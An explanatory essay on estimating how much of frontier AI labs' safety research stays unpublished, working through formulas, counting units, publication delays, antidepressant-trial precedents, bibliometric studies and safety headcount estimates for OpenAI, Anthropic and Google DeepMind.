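# Estimating how much of AI labs' safety research is never published

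## What the unpublished share is and why it cannot be counted directly

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the most capable general AI models and research how to make them safe. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to follow human intent, look for signs of deception and build safeguards against misuse. The labs publish some of this research as papers, blog posts and reports, and keep the rest internal. The unpublished share is the fraction that the public cannot read by a stated date. Its size matters to outside researchers, who have to guess what the labs already know when they choose their own projects, and to anyone who judges a lab's safety work by what it publishes. Outsiders have to estimate the share because no public record lists all the safety research a lab does.

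Two accounts from inside OpenAI seem to conflict. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left the company, wrote of its safety work that "most of the work which is done isn't published". In an online discussion of that remark, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published". (X-risk, or existential risk, is the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.) The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes both statements.

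Both claims can be true because they concern different work. French-Owen had just described a large staff that worked mostly on practical risks: hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, bioweapons, self-harm, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a text so that a model obeys them). Fewer people worked on theoretical dangers such as AI systems that seek power. Gao was talking only about existential risk, and added that the unpublished work was usually practical and that OpenAI did not do much existential-risk research. If practical work makes up most of the total and mostly stays internal, French-Owen is right about safety research overall and Gao is right about existential-risk research.

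Neither gave a number, and each could see only part of the company. Gao later warned that other staff might have a different experience. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. The two remarks are therefore decent evidence that the unpublished share depends on the kind of research, but weak evidence of its size for either kind.

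### The formula

Write u for the unpublished share, T for all the safety research a lab finished in a period, and P for its published output, meaning the part of T that the public can read by the cut-off date. Then:

u = 1 − P/T

P and T must be in the same unit, and P must count only work that is included in T. If a lab finishes a study in November and releases the paper in March, the paper counts toward the year the study was finished.

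An invented lab, the example lab, published 60 safety papers in a year. (All numbers for this lab are illustrative.) An outsider can count the 60 but does not know T, the total including unpublished papers. The unpublished share, u, is 20 percent if T is 75, 40 percent if T is 100, and 80 percent if T is 300. The higher u is, the less it changes with a given percentage error in T. Raising T by a tenth from 100 to 110 moves u from 40 to about 45 percent, while raising it by a tenth from 600 to 660 moves u only from 90 to about 91 percent. Somebody who has good reason to think that a lab publishes very little can therefore misjudge T badly and still be roughly right about u. The error in the number of unpublished papers can still be large, since that number rises from 540 to 600 in the last case.

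The unpublished share depends greatly on the unit being counted. Suppose an insider with access to the example lab's records found 100 finished projects. Forty of them produced the 60 papers. Of the other 60 projects, 15 ended in one internal paper each and 45 left only slides, code and chat threads. Each project that led to publication yielded eight findings, four of which appeared in a paper, and took three times as many researcher hours as an unpublished project. Each unpublished project yielded three findings.

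| Unit | T | P | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, internal ones included | 75 | 60 | 20% |
| Researcher hours (one unpublished project = 1) | 180 | 120 | 33% |
| Projects | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Results (single findings) | 500 | 160 | 68% |

The same lab, in the same year, holds back a fifth of its papers and two thirds of its results, so a percentage is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it counts papers, projects, results or hours. Counting papers gives the lowest figure because the 45 undocumented projects produced no papers and are therefore left out of T. Counting hours also gives a low figure, partly because the calculation treats every hour on a published project as published, including hours spent on findings that never reached the paper. The best unit depends on the purpose. An outside researcher worried about repeating a lab's work would want projects or results, while someone asking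 where a lab's effort goes would want hours.

The unpublished share, u, also depends on the cut-off date. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If a lab finishes work at an even pace through the year and publishes all of it exactly six months later, only the work finished by the end of June is public on 31 December, so u is 50 percent. By the following 30 June, u for that year's work is zero. More generally, a uniform delay of d months, for any d up to 12, produces an unpublished share of d/12 at the end of the year, even if the lab eventually publishes everything. The reported embargo covers only some of DeepMind's papers, so its effect must be smaller than in this example.

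T also depends on what counts as safety. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Under this very wide definition, T would include a lot of ordinary product work. The post also calls alignment and safety research the shared work of many teams, so counting only the output of teams with "safety" in their names would underestimate T. Some work cannot be sorted into safety and non-safety at all. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, to align models with human wishes, and it later made chatbots commercially viable.

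The result depends on the definition because u is an average of the unpublished shares for each kind of research, weighted by each kind's portion of T. Suppose 20 of the example lab's 100 projects concern existential risk and 14 of those led to publication, while 26 of the 80 practical projects did. The unpublished share is then 30 percent for existential risk and 67.5 percent for practical work, so u is (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 67.5) = 60 percent. French-Owen's sentence and Gao's would both be correct at this lab.

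### Four states of a finished piece of research

Research can be unpublished in several ways, and a method that detects one may miss the others. P includes only research published in full, meaning that an outsider can read what the researchers did and found in enough detail to check it or build on it.

For some other research, the lab tells the public only that it exists and perhaps what it concluded. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an example. It reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the lab assesses the dangers its own models pose. The risk report relied heavily on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the models, but Anthropic published only summaries of the results. Such work counts as unpublished because the public cannot read the research itself. Counting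 every mention as a publication would give a lower u.

Research is delayed when the lab has written it up but not yet released it. A withheld paper, which the lab will never release, looks the same from outside. Sometimes people inside the lab cannot tell the difference either, because a paper can wait for approval until its authors lose interest. Until a paper appears, calling it delayed or withheld is therefore a guess.

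Finally, some research never gets written up. OpenAI set up its alignment blog for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", and says the aim is to share work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. This is good evidence that OpenAI had such work, but it doesn't show how much there was or how much of it the blog has since released.

### Why work stays internal

Which methods can detect unpublished work depends on why it wasn't published. The most common reason is probably the effort of writing a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* attributes most unpublished safety work to lack of time and to results that seem too incremental for a paper, though its author admits to speculating in places. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the author that staff are "generally very free to publish" but weigh the usefulness of a paper against the work of writing it. Research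 dropped for this reason may leave no document to find, but comparing a lab's published output with its staff numbers can still detect it. Labs can openly admit to withholding work because of misuse risk, so that work can show up as a redaction or a bare mention. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* promised as early as 2022 to share alignment research "when it's safe to do so", and a working recipe for getting past a model's safeguards is an obvious thing to withhold. Competition gives labs a motive to delay publication, as with DeepMind's embargo, or to keep a technique secret permanently if it also improves the product. Tracking late releases will catch only the delays. Reputation is the hardest motive to detect, because a lab that withholds an embarrassing finding has little reason to mention that it exists. Former DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* that the company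 had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look bad beside rivals, and a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

### What a direct count would need

In some areas of medicine, researchers have counted unpublished research directly. In the United States, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. The company sets out its methods before the trial and afterwards submits the results, including the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The FDA therefore has a list of these trials regardless of their results.

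*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared that list with the medical journals for 12 antidepressants. The FDA's files held 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers searched databases and the reference lists of review articles for a matching paper, using details such as the dose, the number of patients and the name of the lead investigator. If they found none, they contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline, before calling the trial unpublished. They found papers for 51 trials and none for 23, so u = 1 − 51/74, or 31 percent. Counted in patients, the share was 27 percent (3,449 of 12,564). The two figures are fairly close because the unpublished trials were about the same size as the published ones, which nobody can assume of safety projects.

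Turner and colleagues had the full list of trials, so they could also see which ones were missing from the journals. Of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, all but one had been published. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 had not been published, and 11 more had been published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result. The unpublished share was therefore 3 percent for positive trials and 61 percent for the others. A doctor who read only the journals would have believed that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51 percent. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that Robert Rosenthal, who co-wrote the antidepressant study, named the tendency to leave negative results unpublished the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Nobody has shown that safety research at AI labs follows the same pattern, but the antidepressant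 figures are a strong reason not to assume that a lab's published papers are representative of its unpublished work.

Even with a complete list, u depends on what counts as published. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, extended the data to 105 trials of 16 antidepressants and found 32 with no article of their own, which puts u at 30 percent. But 23 of those 32 had contributed data to articles that pooled several trials. If those count as published, only nine unpublished trials remain and u drops to 9 percent. The pooled articles gave separate results on the main question, whether the drug beat a placebo, for only five of the 23 trials, so the higher figure is closer to the share of trials whose main result a reader could not find. P also contains mistakes, even after a careful search. De Vries and colleagues found an article for one trial that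 the 2008 study had classed as unpublished.

A later study of four newer antidepressants, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), has the same ambiguity. It found that 6 of 30 trials had no publication and another two had appeared only in a pooled paper, so u is 20 or 27 percent, depending on whether the pooled paper counts as publication. Employees of one manufacturer had referred to one of the six unpublished trials as "data on file", a drug-industry example of research mentioned without detail.

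Frontier labs keep no public register of this kind for safety research, and the FDA's would be hard to copy. A drug company files its trials because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. A trial also has a protocol, a start date and a fixed number of patients, while a safety project may begin as an afternoon's check on a model, grow for three months and then merge into someone else's project. A lab would have to log its projects before it knew the results, count them in a unit that outsiders accept, and give the log to someone with no stake in what gets published. Without such a log, outsiders can count P but have to infer T from what they can see, such as the number of safety staff or the results that a lab mentions in passing.

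There is no known published estimate of u for any frontier lab. The closest figures measure other things. Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* estimates how much of the published output of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind concerns safety, which is a ratio between two kinds of published work and does not include T. Finke considered the unit of counting the analysis's biggest fault, since a blog post at one company counts the same as a paper at another. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". That evidence concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the majority is a fraction of what METR relied on for its conclusions, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the share of Anthropic's safety research that stays internal.

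## Counting the safety research that labs publish

Careful people reach very different totals for P, a lab's published output, because they differ on where to look, how to count copies of the same study, what qualifies as safety research, and which lab and year to assign the work to.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Their data are now old, but they explain their method well. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered January 2020 to March 2025 and added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. Finke (January 2026), in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, asked what fraction of the items listed on three company sites concerned safety. *How much of ML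 research is about AI safety?*, a tracker from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Study | Items searched | Safety items | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Company sites and a preprint server | 80 | The company that hosts the paper or employs its first author |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 papers on generative AI | 1,178, of which 383 from companies | Every institution with an author, in full or by share of authors |
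| Finke | 59 from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic, 233 from DeepMind | Given only as a share over time | The owner of the site |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 conference papers | 2,328, of which Google DeepMind led 42 | The lead organisation, or any organisation with an author |

### Where to look

Delaney and colleagues searched for papers in two ways. They read through the posts on the three companies' sites for links to papers, and they ran a program over arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. The program picked out papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. The first published version of the report counted 61 papers, and the corrected version, from September 2024, counted 80. The first version missed almost a quarter of these because a fault in the code had wrongly excluded relevant arXiv papers.

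The corrected count was still incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the report, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the search had missed about half of the lab's work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts compute. Conmy listed three papers, two more that would count under a generous definition, and two blog posts. Delaney replied that most of the papers had none of the search terms in their titles and no link from the company's site. One of them is called *The Hydra Effect*, which no list of safety keywords would catch. The five papers would have raised the report's interpretability total from 19 to 24, but Delaney declined to add them because doing so would have been ad hoc and inconsistent between companies. That choice is reasonable for comparing labs but wrong for estimating u, because every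 missing paper looks like unpublished work.

Finke's program had a similar gap. It read Anthropic's main research page but not the separate blog of the company's alignment researchers. A commenter pointed this out and gave 15 examples from the blog, a large number compared with the total of 86 Anthropic items. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. The gap may also have distorted the result Finke found most surprising, a steady fall in the share of Anthropic's output that was about safety. The blog is newer than the research page and almost entirely about safety, so leaving it out removes safety items mostly from the later years.

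Ready-made databases can miss an entire lab. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, held no Anthropic papers, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' sites. Conference proceedings leave out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which affects some labs more than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists research on extreme risks, in any format, from 2023 to May 2026, with 46 items for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind and 28 for OpenAI. In the conference tracker, authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 safety papers, authors from OpenAI on 74 and authors from Anthropic on 51. The two counts also differ in their definitions and in how they treat coauthors, but Anthropic probably falls from first to last partly because it publishes so much on its own sites. If so, a count based on conferences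 would overstate Anthropic's unpublished share more than the other labs'.

A second search can show roughly how much the first one missed. Suppose one search for the example lab's safety papers finds 48, and an independent search finds 40, of which 32 are also on the first list. The second search found two thirds of the papers on the first list. If it also found two thirds of all the lab's published safety papers, the total is 40 divided by two thirds, or 60. Together the searches found 56, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same prominent papers, which is likely here.

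### Copies and blog posts

One study can appear as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper, and counting all three inflates P and lowers u. Strauss and colleagues removed items with matching titles, generally kept the peer-reviewed version, and dropped blog posts that only repeated a paper. Matching by title misses duplicates when a title changes. Of the 999 safety papers for 2026 in the conference tracker, 45 had changed title so much before final publication that the program could not retrieve the full text.

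Strauss and colleagues also noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. The data did include an earlier version under a different title, listed with no citations. This hardly affects P, because the study still counts once, but it would greatly affect a count that weighted papers by citations.

Blog posts without a matching paper are harder to count. Delaney and colleagues included only research that the company itself called a paper. They therefore counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", informal notes that Anthropic's site lists as a paper, but left out DeepMind posts that Conmy considered comparable. Using the companies' own labels avoids having to judge quality, but it makes labs with a looser definition of a paper appear to publish more.

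A better count would include any post that explains what the researchers did and found, whatever the lab calls it. Somebody has to look at each post, as the 15 examples from Anthropic's alignment blog show. One was a set of announcements about a fellowship programme, which is not research. Another, on "subliminal learning", also exists as a paper and should count only once. Most of the others seem to be research that Finke's count should have included.

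### What counts as safety

Recent studies use language models for most of the sorting. Finke gave a Gemini model only the titles, asked for the probability that each item concerned safety, capabilities or something else, and rounded the safety probability to yes or no. Rounding can miss many safety items. If ten titles each have a 40 percent chance of being safety research, about four of them should be, but the rounded count is zero. The conference tracker's model reads the abstract as well as the title, which helps with papers like *The Hydra Effect*. Strauss and colleagues first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias" and "testing". This removed about half of the 9,439 papers, and a language model then cut the rest down to 1,178.

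The definition of safety research probably affects the count more than the choice of model used to classify papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and called the definitions the study's main design decision. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, while ethics and the reliability of ordinary models had separate classes. The model classified 2,182 papers, or 3.1 percent, as safety research. For the same years, the conference tracker, which uses a similar definition but covers fewer conferences, has 1,320 safety papers out of 41,114, or 3.2 percent. The shares are close, but the two classifiers may label many individual papers differently.

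A wider definition gives a much larger share. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a project that tracks scientific publishing, included topics such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. It estimated that about 30,000 safety-related articles appeared worldwide from 2017 to 2022, about 2 percent of all AI research. The share in the conference tracker for 2019 to 2022 is 0.7 percent. Some of the gap must come from the tracker covering only three conferences, while ETO's estimate covers all articles.

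Even experts with similar aims produce different lists. The Future of Life Institute counts work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes research on capabilities, papers on hallucination (models stating falsehoods as fact) and the cards that labs release with their models. Its list for 2025 has 20 items for Anthropic, nine for OpenAI and nine for Google DeepMind. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists selected papers and blog posts, has 21 for Anthropic, 13 for OpenAI and 14 for DeepMind. The totals for Anthropic are close, but the review's total for DeepMind is over 50% higher than the institute's.

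The best definition of safety research depends on the purpose, but P and T must be counted using the same one. Suppose 21 of the example lab's 60 published safety papers concern existential risk, and the lab wrote 75 safety papers of all kinds, including internal ones. Someone who counts only those 21 as published, out of 75, gets an unpublished share of 72 percent instead of 20 percent. This mistake is easy to make with a ready-made list, because the strictest lists cover extreme risks, while a lab's safety staff also work on many other topics.

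### Who gets the credit

The conference tracker lists 42 safety papers led by Google DeepMind and 107 with at least one DeepMind author. It counts a company as the lead only if the company's own authors led the paper, so one DeepMind researcher among university authors is not enough. Fellowship programmes get credit even if they appear only in the acknowledgements, which is one reason MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with mentors, has 48 papers, more than any lab led. The search also missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

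The headline figure of 1,178 safety and reliability papers in Strauss and colleagues' count includes 795 from universities, which have no bearing on what labs publish. The other 383 came from companies. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there. This reduced the companies' total to 255, which means that, on average, company staff made up about two thirds of the authors on a company paper.

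The Future of Life Institute's count extends Stein-Perlman's *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which mostly ignores collaborations between labs and outsiders. Stein-Perlman admitted to having no principled policy on them and called this "pretty bad". Such a list can leave out joint work led by the lab's own staff, which makes P too low.

The right rule depends on what T measures. If T is the number of studies that the lab ran, P should include only papers that its staff led. If T is in researcher hours, dividing credit for each paper among its authors comes closer, although equal shares are crude because the first author did most of the work on many papers. Counting every paper with at least one author from the lab would make sense only if T also included every university project that a lab employee had helped with, which seems very hard to estimate. That count is still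 useful as an upper limit on P.

### Which year

Outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a study, so they have to use the publication date. This has little effect on the estimate for a lab with steady output, because papers held over from last year make up for those that will appear next year, but it raises u, the estimated unpublished share, for a growing lab. If a lab doubles its research every year and publishes all of it after six months, the papers that come out in a calendar year equal only 71 percent (1/√2) of the work finished that year. The unpublished share then appears to be 29 percent, even though the lab eventually publishes everything.

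A single paper can also have several dates. Researchers may post a preprint in autumn and present it at a conference the following summer, so a count based on conferences puts it a year later than one based on preprints. The periods covered can also differ. Finke's data begin in 2016 for OpenAI, 2021 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepMind. The companies' totals of 59, 86 and 233 items work out at about 6, 17 and 78 a year, and a large part of that difference reflects what each company chooses to list on its site. The Future of Life Institute counts eight items for Anthropic in 2026 and 20 in 2025, but the 2026 figure only covers January to May.

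### The safety share of published work

A commenter objected that Finke could not work out from public data what share of the labs' research is on safety, because the labs publish little of their work on frontier models. DeepMind also does a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models and can publish it freely, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. Finke, who had not worked at a lab, replied that at least the successful results should appear after about six months. The commenter answered that frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful.

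The objection is right, and the size of the problem can be worked out. Let s be the true safety share of a lab's research, u the unpublished share of its safety research, and v the unpublished share of everything else. The safety share of what it publishes is then:

s(1 − u) / [s(1 − u) + (1 − s)(1 − v)]

Suppose safety is 10 percent of a lab's research, and the lab withholds 40 percent of its safety work and 90 percent of its other work. Safety would then make up 40 percent of its publications (0.06 out of 0.15), four times the true share. The two shares would be equal if the lab published the same fraction of both kinds. Finke's reply would save the method only if the withheld fraction of other work (v) fell to about that of safety work (u) after a few months, and the commenter argued that most work on frontier models is never published.

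The same problem affects the company data from Strauss and colleagues, in which 383 of 2,540 papers, or 15 percent, concern safety and reliability. (The row headed "All Generative AI" gives 2,157 for companies, but it seems to leave out the safety papers, since the four figures in that table add up to exactly 9,439.) The problem affects estimates of u less, because they depend only on the safety papers, not on how much other research a lab leaves unpublished.

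### How counting errors change the unpublished share

Missing a published paper raises the estimate of u, the unpublished share, and crediting a lab with a paper that outsiders led lowers it. The size of the error depends on how T, the total number of papers, is estimated. If T is estimated separately, for instance from the size of the safety staff, every missed paper is counted as unpublished. If T is the sum of P, the published count, and the known unpublished papers, an error in P also changes T, so u moves less.

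Suppose the example lab wrote 75 papers and published 60 of them, and that 12 of the 60 appeared only on a team's blog. Its researchers were also coauthors on 35 safety papers led by outsiders. (All numbers are illustrative.)

| Count | P | u if T is fixed at 75 | u if T is P plus 15 unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the team's blog | 48 | 36% | 24% |
| Correct | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Includes papers led by outsiders | 95 | −27% | 14% |

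A negative share is impossible, so a negative result means that P includes work that T does not. Smaller errors of the same kind leave u positive and are much harder to notice. With 10 outsider-led papers instead of 35, the fixed T would give an unpublished share of 7 percent, which looks plausible. The two errors can also cancel out, so a plausible u is poor evidence that the count was sound.

### A counting rule

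The following rule suits a T made up of studies that the lab's own staff led.

1. Search the lab's research pages, the separate blogs of its teams, a preprint server and the main conferences. Search by author as well as by keyword.
2. Merge all versions of a study into one item, comparing authors and abstracts as well as titles. Keep a blog post that has no paper if it explains what the researchers did and found. Leave out announcements and system cards.
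3. Write down the definition of safety before sorting, and use the same definition for T. If a language model does the sorting, give it the abstracts and have a person check the doubtful cases.
4. Credit the lab if the first author was on its staff. List papers led by outsiders separately, including those by visiting fellows whom the lab's researchers mentored.
5. Date each item by its first full public version, and state the cut-off date.

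For the example lab, the search turns up 190 records. Merging the copies leaves 128 studies, of which 18 first appeared in another year and 15 are not safety research. Researchers outside the lab led 35 of the remaining 95, so P is 60.

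## Comparing safety headcount with published output

A count of published papers gives P but not T, the total that includes unpublished work. One way to estimate T is to ask how much research a safety staff of a given size would normally finish. Let N be the safety headcount, the number of people at the lab whose main work is safety. Let r be the output rate, the number of publishable results that one safety researcher supposedly finishes in a year. The expected output is then E = N × r, and E takes the place of T in the formula for the unpublished share:

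u ≈ 1 − P/(N × r)

A lab with 50 safety researchers who each finish one paper a year should produce 50 papers a year. If it publishes only 30, the unpublished share, u, is about 40 percent. The headcount, N, should be in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

The method doesn't require evidence of the unpublished work, but it multiplies two uncertain numbers, N and r. Doubling either one halves the estimated published share, 1 − u. If the true N and the true r could each be anywhere from half to twice the best guess, E could be anywhere from a quarter of the best guess to four times as much.

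### A precedent from government secrecy

Galison (2004), a historian of science at Harvard, used a similar comparison in *Removing Knowledge* to estimate how much knowledge the United States government keeps classified. He compared the four million people who held a security clearance with the country's 500,000 college professors, a ratio of eight to one. If a cleared person and a professor produced equal amounts of knowledge, eight ninths of the total, or 89 percent, would be secret. The ratio is too high because it leaves out inventors, industrial scientists and programmers, who Galison acknowledged also produce knowledge, and because it counts many people with clearances, such as soldiers and guards, who write no research.

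Galison also compared the flow of documents. In 2001 officials classified material about 33 million times, at roughly ten pages each, or 330 million pages in total. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages that year. After allowing for declassified pages, Galison estimated that the classified world was growing about five times as fast as a great library. A third calculation used the $5.5 billion the government spent in 2001 on keeping classified documents secure and the Department of Energy's cost of about $0.30 per document. Galison concluded that about 7.5 billion pages were secret, but dividing the total spending by the cost per document gives about 18 billion documents, or over 180 billion pages at ten pages each.

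The final estimate was that the classified world is five to ten times larger than the open literature, which corresponds to an unpublished share of 83 to 91 percent. That range leaves out a large uncertainty about what to count. Only 260,678 of the classifications in 2001 were original decisions, and the rest covered documents that drew on material already classified. At ten pages each, the original decisions account for 2.6 million pages, about 4 percent of what Harvard's libraries added. The derivative documents surely contain some new work, so the right figure is between 2.6 million and 330 million pages, but Galison's numbers are not enough to narrow it further.

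Estimates for AI labs have the same two problems. Some safety staff do no research, and papers may differ greatly in size from one organisation to another.

### Where headcounts come from

Outsiders usually estimate N from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, author lists and company statements. Team pages mix research with other work. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* web page describes a team that develops methods and datasets for training Claude, Anthropic's model, and tries to give it the ideal persona. Some of that is research and some is product development, so even a full list of the team's members would not show how many are researchers.

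LinkedIn includes people who aren't named on any team page, but many job titles at AI labs are too vague to show whether the holder works on safety. Author lists are better evidence that somebody does research, but they leave out anyone whose work is never published, and those are the people it is most important to count. If the example lab has 400 safety staff and only 100 have ever been authors on a paper, an author list gives an N of 100 and makes the lab seem much more open than it is.

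Company statements give totals, usually for the whole workforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Its figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The 2026 figure is only a very loose upper limit for N.

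Anthropic has also released a measure of its safety effort based on computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Taking 6 percent of the 5,300 employees, or about 320, would be a poor estimate of N because the 5,300 include sales staff and many others who do no research, and a safety researcher may need much less computing power than a colleague who trains new models.

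Reorganisations make N even harder to track over time. Constantin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, according to the *Financial Times*, in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Anyone who counts staff by team name could drop a whole group from N while its members continue the same work elsewhere in the company.

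### Two tallies

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed public list of safety staff. It estimates how many people do technical safety research at 70 organisations, including 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's publications, and called the final numbers an "intuitive guess". The count was meant to cover teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

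*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, made a "rough estimate" and suggested that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column on an independent site, puts the estimate at about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. These figures are secondhand, and no reputable source is known to confirm them. Mentat also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those are included in the 373, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them.

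| Lab | McAleese, 2025 | Olson, March 2026, according to Mentat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 170 together with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 together with Google DeepMind |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | about 373 |

Olson's total is more than four times McAleese's. OpenAI accounts for about two thirds of the difference. The gap is much smaller for the other two labs, where Olson's figure is about 170 and McAleese's is about 70.

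Staff growth between the two tallies explains a little of the gap. Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 employees in 21 months, which is almost 9 percent a month, or 64 percent in half a year, roughly the time between the tallies. If safety staff at all three labs had grown that fast, McAleese's 85 would have become about 140, closing a fifth of the gap. Safety staff probably grew more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles in a year, so the company's total headcount doesn't reliably show how fast its safety teams grew.

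Differences in coverage explain even less. McAleese's list omits xAI, but including it would add only two or three people. The list also counts policy and governance staff in a separate table, which has ten each for OpenAI and DeepMind and none for Anthropic. The figures in that table are rough too, since McAleese guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety.

McAleese may have missed people. One commenter put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the 2025 analysis had raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that it was probably still undercounting by 50 to 100 percent. Correcting for that would bring the three labs' total to about 130 to 170. The inference is fairly weak, because some of the upward revision came from a change of model. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from one person, while the 2025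 version assumed that each had been its current size since the year it was founded. McAleese accepted that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind could be too low, and named staff who work on safety only some of the time as a weakness of the approach.

Differing definitions of safety staff probably explain most of the remaining difference. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. This fits French-Owen's account that most of OpenAI's safety staff worked on practical risks. OpenAI could therefore have had around 15 people doing the kind of research McAleese had in mind and around 200 in safety roles of all kinds.

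There is a further problem with using McAleese's numbers to estimate u. Asked how the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind came about, McAleese replied that one approach was to look at the labs' research agendas and outputs and estimate the staff from those. Taken to the extreme, this makes the headcount method circular. If someone assumes that each researcher publishes k papers a year and sets N at P/k, then:

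u ≈ 1 − P/((P/k) × r) = 1 − k/r

P drops out, so with k at 0.5 and r at 0.8, the estimated unpublished share u is 37.5 percent for every lab, however much it publishes. McAleese also used staff lists, so the estimate is only partly circular. But a lab that hides most of its work will still seem to have fewer researchers than it does, which makes the estimate of its unpublished share too low.

### Finding an output rate

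The obvious way to measure r is to find safety groups that publish nearly everything and divide the number of papers they publish in a year by their staff. Among the candidates, McAleese's table lists 10 FTEs at Redwood Research, which develops ways to control models that may be untrustworthy, 19 at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and 31 at METR. Someone would still have to count each group's papers by the same rule used for P. No measurement supports the rates of 0.3 and 0.8 assumed below.

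Few groups are good benchmarks for this comparison. METR cannot publish everything it learns inside labs, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment showed. MATS has 20 FTEs in McAleese's table, but trainees and outside mentors do much of the work on its many papers. University groups publish most of what they finish, but professors also teach, and a group of doctoral students is hard to convert into FTEs.

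Benchmark groups also leave some work unpublished. Suppose a group finishes enough work for ten papers and publishes seven. An estimate of r based on those seven will be too low, and the resulting u will measure only how much more the lab holds back than the group does. If that calculation gives u = 25 percent for a lab, the lab's true unpublished share is 1 − (0.75 × 0.7), or 47.5 percent.

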